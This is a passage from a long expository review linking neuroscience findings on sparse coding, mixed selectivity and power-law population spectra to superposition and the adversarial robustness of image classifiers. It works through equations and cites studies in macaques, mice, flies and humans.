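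Superposition can create adversarial weakness, since compression alone produced adversarial examples in networks that had none without it. This does not show that every network with superposition is easy to attack, or that more superposition always means more vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis's adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, and networks whose features formed opposed pairs were less vulnerable than the general trend. Besides the amount of superposition, how easily an attack succeeds depends on which features overlap, how far the activity is from a decision boundary, and how much the image must change to move the interfering features.

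Finding that a visual area of the brain represents more features than it has neurons (superposition) would show that one route to attack might exist, but not that small image changes can exploit it. Finding no superposition would rule out that route but not others.

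## Do sparse codes protect the brain?

In the example with 400 features in 80 dimensions, everyday interference stayed small because only four features were active at once. Neuroscientists call a code sparse if only a small share of its neurons or features is active for any one input, and many brain areas appear to use such codes. Sparse codes were first proposed for reasons unrelated to adversarial attacks, but some researchers now argue that the circuits behind them also make a visual system harder to fool.

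### Why keep most neurons quiet?

The vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons recode their input to remove redundancy, an idea known as efficient coding. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so neurons that each signalled one point's brightness would mostly repeat one another. A neuron that responds to an edge summarises many points. Barlow later argued that the brain describes a scene with as few active neurons as possible.

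Another reason for sparse coding is that spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the energy supply of the human cortex may allow fewer than 1% of its neurons to be substantially active at once. Sparse patterns are also easier to store. In a standard model of memory, N neurons store patterns in the connections between them, and can hold about 0.14N patterns if half the neurons are active in each. If only a small fraction f is active, the limit for large networks is about N/(2f · ln(1/f)), or 11N patterns at 1% activity. Sparse patterns interfere with one another less, although each carries less information.

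Noise may also favour sparseness. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, found that adding random noise during training made artificial networks sparse, since a neuron that is firmly off passes on no noise. The networks stayed sparse after Bricken removed the noise.

All of these explanations favour codes that work well on the inputs an animal normally meets, not codes that withstand calculated ones.

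### How the sparse coding model works

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to represent small patches of natural photographs sparsely. The model describes a patch s as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary Φ, and chooses the weights a that minimise

E = ½‖s − Φa‖² + λ Σ |aₖ|.

Each weight aₖ is the activity of one model neuron. The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on activity with strength λ. Training alternates between finding the best activities for each patch and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. The learned patterns were short edges, much like those that V1 neurons respond to. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, found that a dictionary learned from natural scenes predicted the responses of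 some macaque V1 neurons, those selective for complex patterns, better than standard edge filters did. But matching the patterns that neurons respond to does not show that the neurons are sparsely active.

The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more patterns than the patch has pixels. The patterns therefore cannot all be at right angles to each other, and many combinations of them produce the same patch. The penalty selects a combination with little activity. This differs from superposition, in which features share neurons, because each pattern has its own neuron and the overlaps are between patterns in the input.

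A network can find the best activities through competition within a layer (lateral competition). Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, used a circuit called the locally competitive algorithm, or LCA. Each neuron has an internal state uₖ that changes according to

τ · duₖ/dt = bₖ − uₖ − Σ Gₖₙ aₙ, where the sum runs over all the other neurons.

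Here τ sets the speed, bₖ measures how well the image matches neuron k's pattern, and Gₖₙ is the overlap between the patterns of neurons k and n. Neuron k's activity aₖ is uₖ − λ, or zero if that is negative. Active neurons therefore suppress others in proportion to how much their patterns overlap.

Suppose two patterns of length 1 overlap by 0.6, λ is 0.1, and the image is exactly the first pattern. The matches are 1 and 0.6, so without competition the activities would be 0.9 and 0.5. With competition, the first neuron subtracts 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from the second neuron's match, leaving 0.06. That is below the threshold, so the second neuron stays silent instead of giving a false signal caused by the overlap.

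### Recordings from brains

William Vinje and Jack Gallant tested the idea in awake macaques in 2000. They showed films that imitated what the eye receives as it scans a photograph, and calculated a sparseness index for each V1 neuron:

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n),

where r is the neuron's response to each of n frames. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every frame and 1 if it responds to only one. Responses became sparser when the picture extended beyond the small region that drives the neuron directly, as one would expect if surrounding activity suppresses it.

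The index measures one neuron's activity over time, so it doesn't show how many neurons are active at once. Searching for neurons with an electrode also tends to find the more active ones. Tang and colleagues avoided both problems in 2018 by imaging large groups of neurons in the upper layers of macaque V1, and found that only about 0.5% responded strongly to any given natural image. But weak responses matter for adversarial attacks. The attack in the earlier example changed 399 features by only 0.05 each, and a count of strong responses would miss those changes.

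There is also direct evidence of competition. In 2019, Selmaan Chettih and Christopher Harvey used light to activate single neurons in mouse V1. They found that on average this suppressed nearby neurons with similar tuning more than it suppressed other neurons. Some very similar neurons excited one another, which the model does not predict.

The fruit fly's sense of smell provides a causal test. About 50 types of input channel feed roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. A single large inhibitory neuron limits the response to a typical odour to about 5–10% of these cells. When Lin and colleagues blocked this inhibition in 2014, the responses to different odours became less sparse and more alike. The flies could still learn to tell dissimilar odours apart, but not similar ones. Sparse activity therefore helps flies distinguish similar odours, but Lin and colleagues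 did not search for the mixture most likely to confuse them. The inhibition also acts across the whole population instead of following the overlaps between particular cells.

The most striking sparse responses come from the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded there from patients who had electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of the other pictures. Such neurons became known as concept cells. The name is slightly misleading, because a session can test only about a hundred pictures and can miss other things a neuron responds to. Waydo and colleagues later estimated that around 0.5% of the region's neurons respond to a given item, so each neuron probably responds to 50–150 of the things a person can recognise. Concept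 cells receive the results of visual recognition, so if earlier areas misidentify a face, these cells could represent the wrong person with an equally sparse response.

In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) reviewed responses in many other brain areas and judged that sparseness combined with compression could explain a wide range of those responses. The explanation is plausible, but other models can produce similar responses.

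### Recovering many causes from few measurements

Compressed sensing recovers a signal a with N components, only k of them non-zero, from fewer than N measurements, each a different weighted sum of all the components. Many signals fit the measurements, but the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|aᵢ|, is usually the true one if the weights are random and there are more than about 2k · ln(N/k) measurements. For four active features out of 400, the threshold is about 37 measurements, so the 80 dimensions in the example are more than enough.

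Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2012) reviewed how brains might use compressed sensing in *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis*. A region with sparse activity could send it to another region through far fewer fibres, and the receiving region could reconstruct it. Compressed sensing might also support memory. Their earlier paper, *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, showed that a network's current activity can hold a sparse sequence of past inputs that is longer than the number of neurons. *Sparsity and Compressed Coding in Sensory Systems* (Barranca, Kovačič and colleagues, 2014) used simulations to argue that the sparseness of natural stimuli could explain why early sensory pathways narrow to fewer neurons. These are proposals about what neural circuits could do, and there is much less evidence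 that brains carry out the reconstruction.

Some guarantees in compressed sensing hold for all sufficiently sparse signals, including ones an adversary has picked, rather than only on average. They require the restricted isometry property, which means that the measurements roughly preserve the length of every sparse signal. If the property holds strongly enough, these signals can be recovered, and a little noise in the measurements causes only a small error.

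An attacker can escape this guarantee with a change that is not sparse. In the earlier example, the 399 small changes shifted the layer's activity exactly as feature j would at strength 2. The strengths in the true explanation add up to 399 × 0.05, or about 20, while the false explanation, feature j alone, has a total of only 2. A decoder that minimizes this total will return the false explanation. Assuming that few causes are present makes the decoder accurate on ordinary inputs, but it produces the wrong answer here.

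Brains also have to learn their dictionaries, and a learned dictionary may lack the required property. In *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022), Luther and Seung trained a sparse coding model on handwritten digits, with 784 patterns for 784 pixels. Overlaps are unavoidable in an overcomplete dictionary, but these patterns could all have been at right angles, and ordinary learning still made many of them overlap. For one digit, which activated 122 patterns, the most effective small change to the image changed the code 6.33 times as much, so the property was far from holding. Random noise had little effect, but slightly warping a digit changed the code more than an equally small step towards a different image did.

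### Does competition make a network harder to attack?

Paiton and colleagues based their argument that sparse codes offer protection on the shape of a neuron's response surface, the set of all images that produce the same response. If a neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies a threshold, this surface is flat, like the boundary of a linear readout, so changes to the image at right angles to the neuron's pattern of weights don't affect its response.

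Competition between neurons bends the surface outward. In the two-neuron example, suppose we add a change of size 0.5 at right angles to the first pattern but partly along the second. The match with the first pattern is still 1, but the match with the second rises from 0.6 to 1. Both neurons settle at about 0.56, so the first has dropped from 0.9 even though its own match did not change. The image would have to contain more of the first pattern to bring that neuron back to 0.9. Paiton and colleagues measured this outward bend in nearly all the relevant directions they sampled, and it grew as the dictionary became more overcomplete.

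An attack that follows the gradient moves at right angles to the response surface. If a neuron's surface is flat, an attack that tries to excite it moves parallel to the neuron's pattern from wherever the image starts. If the surface is bent, the attack first turns towards the pattern and then moves along it, so the altered image should come to resemble what the neuron normally detects. When Paiton and colleagues attacked a sparse coding network to turn a handwritten 1 into a 3, the result looked more like a 3.

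They then compared networks with and without an LCA first layer on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The networks had the same number of trainable weights, similar accuracy and equally well-calibrated confidence. The attack changed each image, with no limit on the size of the change, until the network gave a randomly chosen wrong label with 90% confidence. Across 10,000 test images per dataset, fooling the LCA networks took larger changes on average in all but one comparison. The advantage was smaller for CIFAR-10 and for deeper classifiers.

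These results support the prediction about direction better than the claim of general protection. The experiment measured the distance to a confident error, not the smallest change that alters the answer, and Paiton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not studied the decision boundary. Their geometric argument doesn't determine the size of that smallest change either. Competition can even make an active neuron more sensitive to small changes. When both neurons in the example are active, the most effective change moves the first neuron's response by 1.25 times the size of the change, compared with 1.0 without competition. The same process, acting across many overlapping patterns, produces the 6.33-fold amplification that Luther and Seung measured.

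### What can be guaranteed?

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derived a guarantee for a linear classifier that reads a sparse code. No change of L2 size ν can alter the label if

ν ≤ τ/2 and ν ≤ ρ√(1 − η)/c.

The encoder gap τ measures how far the inactive patterns are from switching on. The margin ρ is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, and c is the largest distance between the readout weights of any two classes. The constant η is 0 if combinations of a few patterns keep their length exactly, and approaches 1 if some combinations nearly cancel. Sparseness helps through the first condition, but overlaps between patterns lower the limit set by the second. For Luther and Seung's digit, √(1 − η) could be no more than 0.158, so the second limit would be less than a sixth of its value for patterns at right angles.

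The encoder gap cannot exceed the penalty λ, so the guarantee never extends beyond λ/2. With λ at 0.3 and images scaled to a length of at most 1, the limit is 0.15. Raising λ raises this limit but makes the code cruder. On 200 handwritten digits, the guarantee was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, a method that adds noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote. But this test used 256 patterns for 784 pixels, and a training penalty pushed the patterns towards right angles with each other, so it provides little evidence about overcomplete codes, which have more patterns than pixels.

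*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) gives a bound for a different design, which keeps only the K largest of N coefficients. If the attack does not change which coefficients are kept, the effect of an L∞ attack on a linear classifier shrinks roughly in proportion to K/N, apart from logarithmic factors. The patterns must also be localised, because a pattern that covers the whole image adds up small changes from every pixel.

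Sparse connections can help in a similar way. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compressed images into features that each used only a few pixels. Under attack, classifiers using these features lost accuracy more slowly than classifiers using features that drew on every pixel. The theory is convincing for L∞ attacks, because a feature connected to fewer pixels adds up fewer small changes. It is less convincing for L2 attacks, because a feature with a weight vector of length 1 is equally sensitive however many pixels it uses. Having few connections per neuron is also a different property from having few active neurons.

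### Stronger attacks

In many early tests, the attacker knew little about the sparse layer. For instance, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) reported resistance to attacks computed on other networks in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*. If the sparse network arranges its features differently from those networks, such attacks may fail even if it has weaknesses of its own.

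In *LCANets* (2022), Michael Teti and co-workers put a sparse coding (LCA) layer at the front of standard image and video classifiers. The layer improved accuracy on corrupted images and protected well against an attack that could only query the network. When the attacker had full knowledge of the layer and used projected gradient descent on a set of action videos, the protection largely disappeared. They concluded that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse coding layers are not very robust to such white-box attacks. Sparse layers did make adversarially trained classifiers more robust.

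In presenting the work, Teti groups Paiton and colleagues with researchers whose attacks had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. That seems too harsh, since Paiton and colleagues describe following the gradients of a network that contained a sparse layer. The difference in results more likely comes from the simpler images, shallower classifiers and 90% confidence rule in the earlier experiments.

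Some other white-box results are more favourable. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a sparse first layer that could nearly match adversarial training against L∞ attacks and also resist L1 and L2 attacks. In *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) combined adversarial training with small groups of units, in which a random draw weighted by the inputs picks one unit to stay active. They reported state-of-the-art robustness. Neither result isolates the effect of sparseness. A layer with mostly silent units can hide gradients that an attacker could use, as happened in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, and random choices make gradients even harder to follow. Until someone tests these designs with attacks built to overcome both problems, the failure in *LCANets* deserves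 more weight than these results.

### Few active neurons, many overlapping patterns

Sparse activity and overcompleteness usually appear together in models, but they affect interference differently. In the layer with 400 features and 80 dimensions, raising the number of active features from 4 to 100 increases the typical interference from 0.2 to 1.0. The largest interference from a change of L2 size 1 stays at 2.0, because it depends on the overlaps between features and not on how many were already active. Adding features to the layer mainly raises this worst case, as the earlier table showed.

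Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, note that sensory codes often have many more coding units than inputs, and the primary visual cortex (V1) has on the order of a hundred times as many neurons as the part of the thalamus that feeds it. This expansion could give each pattern its own neuron and so reduce the need for superposition within V1. But it cannot restore distinctions lost earlier, so V1 cannot tell two images apart if they produce the same activity in the optic nerve.

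The two accounts predict opposite effects from adding patterns to the dictionary. Paiton and colleagues found that response surfaces bend more as patterns are added, which should make attacks harder, whereas on the interference account the additional overlaps should make them easier. Researchers could settle this by varying the number of patterns while keeping the number of active neurons and the accuracy fixed, then attacking each network with full knowledge of its sparse layer.

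## Is mixed selectivity the brain's version of superposition?

In many brain areas, single neurons respond to combinations of seemingly unrelated things, such as the picture on a screen and the rule the animal has to apply to it. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It resembles the cat-and-car neuron that researchers took as a sign of superposition, but it typically spreads a few variables over many neurons, whereas superposition packs many features into fewer neurons. Mixed selectivity can still make a readout easier or harder to fool, depending on the amount of mixing and how the readout works.

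### Three kinds of selectivity

Suppose an experiment varies two things, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. A neuron has pure selectivity if its firing rate depends on only one of them. It has linear mixed selectivity if its rate is a sum of separate effects, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if the sum needs an extra term for the combination:

r = r₀ + aA + bB + cAB, with c different from zero.

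Researchers classify a neuron by fitting its responses with and without the last term. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* did this for neurons that respond to social gaze.

Linear mixing only rotates the code. If one neuron's rate, measured from its baseline, is (A + B)/√2 and another's is (A − B)/√2, each neuron responds to both variables. But the directions for A and B are still at right angles, so a linear readout recovers either variable with no interference. Nonlinear mixing adds directions to the code, which lets linear readouts compute more functions.

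The standard example is "A or B but not both", known as exclusive or (XOR). Take two neurons whose rates are A and B, and a readout with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The total must stay below θ when A and B are both 0, so θ is positive. It must exceed θ when only one of them is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ, and their sum is greater than 2θ. But that sum is the total when A and B are both 1, and it must then stay below θ, so no weights can compute XOR.

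A third neuron with the rate AB solves the problem. The readout A + B − 2AB equals 1 when exactly one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, every total is 0.5 away from it. The weight vector has length √(1 + 1 + 4), or about 2.45, so each activity pattern lies 0.5/2.45, or about 0.20, from the boundary. No other linear readout of these three neurons leaves a wider margin. This flexibility can reduce robustness. Reading A alone leaves a margin of 0.5, so someone who could alter the activity directly could reverse the XOR answer with a change only 41% as large as the one needed to reverse the readout of A.

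The margin depends on how the neurons mix A and B. If each of the four combinations of A and B has its own neuron, the margin is 0.5 for A, for B and for XOR. This code needs one more neuron, but larger codes of this kind have their own weakness.

### Mixing in the prefrontal cortex

Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in 2013 how much nonlinear mixing a real population can contain. They analysed 237 neurons recorded from two monkeys in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area important for flexible behaviour. A monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. It then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects from an array by looking at them in order. With twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test, the task had 24 conditions.

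There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these groupings a linear readout could reproduce, and converted the number into a dimensionality with a maximum of 24. If every neuron had only added up separate effects, the dimensionality could not have exceeded 8: three for the first object, three for the second, one for the kind of test and one for the average response. The estimate for the prefrontal neurons was close to the maximum. Because 237 neurons were too few to show this directly, the researchers added copies of the recorded neurons with the object labels swapped.

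When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, even though a readout could still decode which objects they had seen. The loss came from the nonlinear part of the responses. This suggests the monkeys needed the mixture to do the task, although a lapse of attention could both reduce the dimensionality and cause the mistake. In a 2016 review, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and Rigotti argued that high dimensionality lets one population serve many tasks through simple readouts.

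Experiments on mice gave a similar result for XOR itself. The mice in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* had to combine two visual cues, shown at different times, to decide which way to turn. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the XOR of the cues on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex.

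### Does mixing make a code more reliable?

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) concluded in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that mixing can make a code more reliable, nearly the opposite of what the XOR example suggests. They considered stimuli with K features, each taking one of n values, and codes in which each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. A code with O = 1 is pure. In a code with O = 2, one neuron might respond only to red squares and another only to blue squares. To compare the codes fairly, they gave each the same energy, defined as the sum of the squared firing rates.

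The two most similar stimuli usually limit a code's reliability, because noise is most likely to confuse them. If Δ is the distance between their activity patterns and P is the energy, then

Δ²/P = 2O/K.

More mixing therefore increases the distance between patterns without adding spikes. For three features with five values each, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, their formula gives an error rate of about 1 in 700 for the pure code and 1 in 800,000 for the code that mixes features in pairs. But mixing requires more neurons. With six features of ten values each, a fully mixed code needs a million neurons, compared with 60 for a pure code.

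Johnston and colleagues calculated error rates for an ideal decoder, which in effect compares the activity with the expected pattern for every stimulus and picks the closest. A linear readout of one feature divides the space of activity patterns with a single flat boundary. The table shows results for both decoders on codes for six two-valued features, where each code has an energy of 1. The last two columns give the L2 size of the smallest change in activity that reaches a decision boundary.

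| Features combined by each neuron | Neurons | Ideal decoder | Linear readout of one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.71 | 0.125 |

In the fully mixed code, each of the 64 stimuli has its own neuron. To read one feature, a linear readout must give 32 neurons a positive weight and 32 a negative one, so an attacker can bring it to its threshold by shifting each neuron by only 0.016 in the right direction. The code has no superposition, since the 64 patterns are all at right angles to one another, but many small, aligned changes still add up to a large effect on the readout. Mixing features in pairs makes the ideal decoder more reliable without harming the linear readout. Heavier mixing helps only if later stages can do more than a single weighted sum.

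These results are also limited in what they imply for adversarial images, because the main benefit applies to noise that enters after the neurons have encoded the stimulus, while an altered image changes the stimulus itself. When Johnston and colleagues added input noise that shifted features to neighbouring values, all the codes made errors equally often. When the noise could shift features further, it sometimes hurt the more mixed codes most. An adversarial perturbation resembles this input noise, except that an attacker chooses it.

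Johnston and colleagues also looked for mixing in a task where it would not help a linear readout. Monkeys judged the category of a moving pattern and, on some trials, made an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, 31 still responded to particular combinations of category and eye movement. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the brain may mix variables for reliability as well as flexibility. The finding fits this idea, but neurons might also mix variables simply because their inputs do.

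### Telling things apart and treating them alike

A code has to give different responses to similar inputs when the difference matters (discrimination), but similar responses to noisy versions of the same input (generalisation). Omri Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied this trade-off in 2013, using model neurons that mixed two sources of information through random connections. The balance between discrimination and generalisation depended on the share of inputs each neuron responded to.

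In a simple model where each neuron fires when a random weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, a sparser code separates related inputs better but also amplifies noise. Consider two related inputs with a correlation of 0.5, and two noisy versions of one input with a correlation of 0.9. If the threshold lets half the neurons fire, the correlation between responses is 0.33 for the related inputs and 0.71 for the noisy versions. If only 1% fire, the correlations drop to about 0.12 and 0.54.

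In all the realistic cases that Barak and colleagues analysed, the best share was close to 10%. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* found a similar optimum of 10–15% in a model of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but it fell to 4–5% once the model could replace old neurons with new ones. The same reasoning applies to flies. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* points out that if only one Kenyon cell responded to each odour, the fly would miss the odour whenever that cell failed to fire.

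All of these models use random noise, so they don't measure a code's response to the worst possible difference.

### Codes that are both flexible and general

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, asked whether real neural populations can support both flexibility and generalisation. Two monkeys learned whether to release or keep holding a button after each of four pictures, and which pictures would bring a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures changed at once without warning. Once the monkeys had seen one or more pictures under the new rules, they did better than chance on the pictures they had not yet seen under those rules. They had evidently learned that there were two contexts.

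Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and used two measures. The first was the average accuracy of linear readouts over all 35 divisions, which is high if the code is flexible. The second was the accuracy of a readout trained on some conditions and tested on others. For example, a readout might learn to distinguish the contexts using only rewarded trials, then be tested on unrewarded ones. If it succeeds, the neurons represent context in a form that generalises, which the researchers call abstract.

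The populations did well on both measures. Just before a picture appeared, context and the reward value of the previous trial were abstract in all three areas. Linear readouts at that point averaged 70–75% accuracy over the 35 divisions, rising to 88–89% after the picture appeared. A simulated code with the same degree of abstraction but no nonlinear mixing was less flexible than the real one. On error trials, readouts for context generalised less well, although ordinary decoding of context was not significantly worse.

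The three neurons from the XOR example show how a code can combine the two properties. Let the third neuron have the rate gAB, where g is its strength. A readout for A trained only on trials with B = 1 also works on trials with B = 0 if g is less than 1. At g = 1, one of the test patterns falls on the boundary. At g = 0.5, the readout for A generalises and a linear readout can still compute XOR, but the XOR margin shrinks from 0.20 at g = 1 to 0.12. A slightly distorted code can therefore be both general and flexible, but functions that depend on the distortion are easy to disrupt.

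The balance can also change with experience, as *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found in monkeys. People may use similar codes. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from people playing a pursuit game and found neurons that mixed the positions of the player, the prey and the predator with the direction of gaze.

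### Why mixing is not superposition

In Rigotti and colleagues' monkey experiment, three variables described every condition: the first object, the second object and the kind of test. Even if each of the 24 conditions counts as a separate feature, there were about ten recorded neurons per feature. The earlier example of superposition had five features per neuron. Nonlinear mixing usually expands a code into more dimensions, whereas superposition compresses it into fewer. Mixed selectivity alone is therefore not enough for the interference formula for superposition to apply to a population.

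A neuron can respond to several things for many reasons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small artificial network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network can use the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, so some of its neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y. Each neuron looks mixed to an observer who varies x and y, even though the network has four neurons for only two features. A network may also use one neuron for two features that usually occur together, or training may stop at an untidy solution that works.

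Random wiring is also enough to produce mixing. *Reservoir computing* leaves the connections inside a network random and trains only the readout. In a model of this type, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found mixed selectivity in 99.9% of 1,000 neurons.

None of this rules out superposition in the brain. The prefrontal neurons in these experiments must also serve many other tasks over a monkey's life. Across all those tasks, they could represent more features than there are neurons, but an experiment with eight or 24 conditions cannot test that.

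### The search for superposition in recordings

The most direct attempt so far is *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, by Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023). They reasoned that if features share neurons, some directions in activity space should be easier to interpret than single neurons are. To find such directions, they grouped images that evoked similar patterns of activity and took the centre of each group as a direction. They then used a separate image model to score each direction by how similar its five most activating images were. In a test on artificial neurons, this kind of image comparison matched human judgements moderately well for early layers.

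Klindt and colleagues found that the directions scored higher than the 256 neurons in the layer they examined of an image classifier. They then applied the method to three sets of recordings from biological visual systems and found that their conclusions largely held. They describe this as evidence that the brain might use superposition.

The evidence is weak because it does not distinguish superposition from a rotated code. In the example with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, the directions for A and B are easier to interpret than either neuron, but there are only two features for two neurons. To show superposition, the researchers would need to find more separate features than neurons, with overlapping directions. The method may also be biased towards the directions it finds, because images that evoke similar activity tend to look alike. The centre of a group of these images is therefore likely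 to score well even if it does not match a feature that the brain uses.

More recent work has developed the theory further than the evidence. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines three steps. The first uses mathematical results that indicate when a trained classifier recovers the underlying features of its data up to a linear mixture. The second uses compressed sensing to indicate when a sparse code can undo that mixture, and the third uses behavioural tests to check whether people can interpret the result. The framework could help researchers look for superposition in brain recordings, but it is not itself a measurement of a brain.

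In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) examined how superposition can make two systems look less alike than they are. Researchers often judge how brain-like a network is by matching its neurons to a brain's, or by predicting the activity of one from the other. If one system gives each feature its own neuron and another mixes three features equally in each neuron, the best-matched neurons have a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both systems represent the same features.

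Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the features of two image classifiers. They then used those features, instead of the classifiers' original neurons, to predict activity in brain scans of people viewing thousands of photographs. For one person, whose results resembled those of three others, predictions improved by 13.9% with ResNet50 and 3.5% with a vision transformer. This suggests that some of the features the autoencoders found are also relevant to the brain. It is not evidence that the brain stores them in superposition, because the researchers separated features only in the classifiers. They caution that the autoencoders may have built new features instead of recovering existing ones, and that it is uncertain whether brains have superposition.

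### What a small sample of neurons cannot show

Suppose a brain area has a million neurons and represents 10,000 features without superposition, so each feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. Recording 300 of the neurons captures only 300 dimensions of this space, and 10,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 300 dimensions. If each feature involves many neurons, the typical overlap in the sample is about 1/√300, or 0.06, so the recording would appear to show superposition that the brain area does not have.

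Using a small set of stimuli biases estimates of dimensionality downward, because average responses to 24 conditions, for example, can vary in at most 24 dimensions, however many features the neurons represent. In brain scans, each measured point combines the activity of a great many neurons, so its response can be mixed even if no single neuron's is.

Recording more neurons and showing more images would reduce these problems, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as a feature. A direction they can decode may have no effect on any later neuron. A more decisive test would use a circuit small enough to record completely, such as the about 50 types of input channel in the fly's sense of smell. If later neurons respond to more independent properties of odours than there are channels, and activating the neural pattern for one property produces a measurable false signal for another,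 the circuit has the kind of superposition that causes interference.

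## How compressed are cortical codes, and are they smooth?

Nobody can yet count the features that a brain area represents, but recordings of thousands of neurons can show how many dimensions its activity fills, and how evenly. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues found a simple pattern in how activity fills these dimensions in the visual cortex of mice. They also proved a theorem that links this pattern to whether slightly different images can evoke sharply different responses, the sensitivity an attacker would look for.

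### Measuring how evenly a code fills its space

Principal component analysis finds the direction in activity space along which a population's responses vary most across a set of images. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and continues until no variance is left. The variances along these directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on in descending order, are the spectrum of the code. (They are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together.)

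If 100 neurons vary independently and by the same amount, the 100 variances are equal and the spectrum is flat. If the neurons all rise and fall together, only λ₁ is above zero. Pospisil and Pillow explain in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2024) that each neuron encodes a separate feature in the first case, while all 100 encode the same feature in the second. Real codes fall between these extremes. Many spectra roughly follow a power law, λₙ = c/n^α, where a larger α means that the spectrum falls more steeply and the code is more redundant.

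One common measure of dimensionality is the participation ratio, (Σλₙ)²/Σλₙ², which is 100 for the first population and 1 for the second. Another is the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance. The table gives both for 10,000 neurons.

| Exponent α | Variance in the first 10 components | Components needed for 75% of the variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
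| 0 (flat) | 0.1% | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | about 5,650 | about 4,030 |
| 1 | 30% | about 870 | 58 |
| 1.2 | 51% | about 100 | 17 |

When α is 1, the two measures differ by a factor of 15, so saying that a code "has 58 dimensions" means little without a definition of dimensionality.

A spectrum also doesn't show how many features a code represents. If features vary independently and by the same amount, the earlier example's 400 features spread evenly over 80 dimensions produce 80 equal variances, and so do 80 features at right angles to each other. The spectrum therefore shows how many dimensions the features share, but not whether they are in superposition.

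### The recordings from mice

Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in V1 while mice viewed 2,800 photographs, each shown twice. They used calcium imaging, in which a microscope detects a glow that brightens when a neuron fires.

V1 activity changes from one showing of an image to the next, and ordinary principal component analysis would have counted this noise as part of the code. The researchers therefore used a cross-validated version. They found the components from the first showing of every image, then measured how much the activity along each component covaried between the two showings. Noise that differs between showings cancels out on average, leaving the variance that depends on the image.

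As Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) summarise the result in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, the variances followed a power law with an exponent close to 1 from about the tenth component onwards. The 50th component thus had about ten times the variance of the 500th. The number of dimensions the method could detect rose with the number of images, from about 30 for a set of 32 images to about 1,000 for the full 2,800, according to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*.

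### Why the exponent should exceed 1 + 2/d

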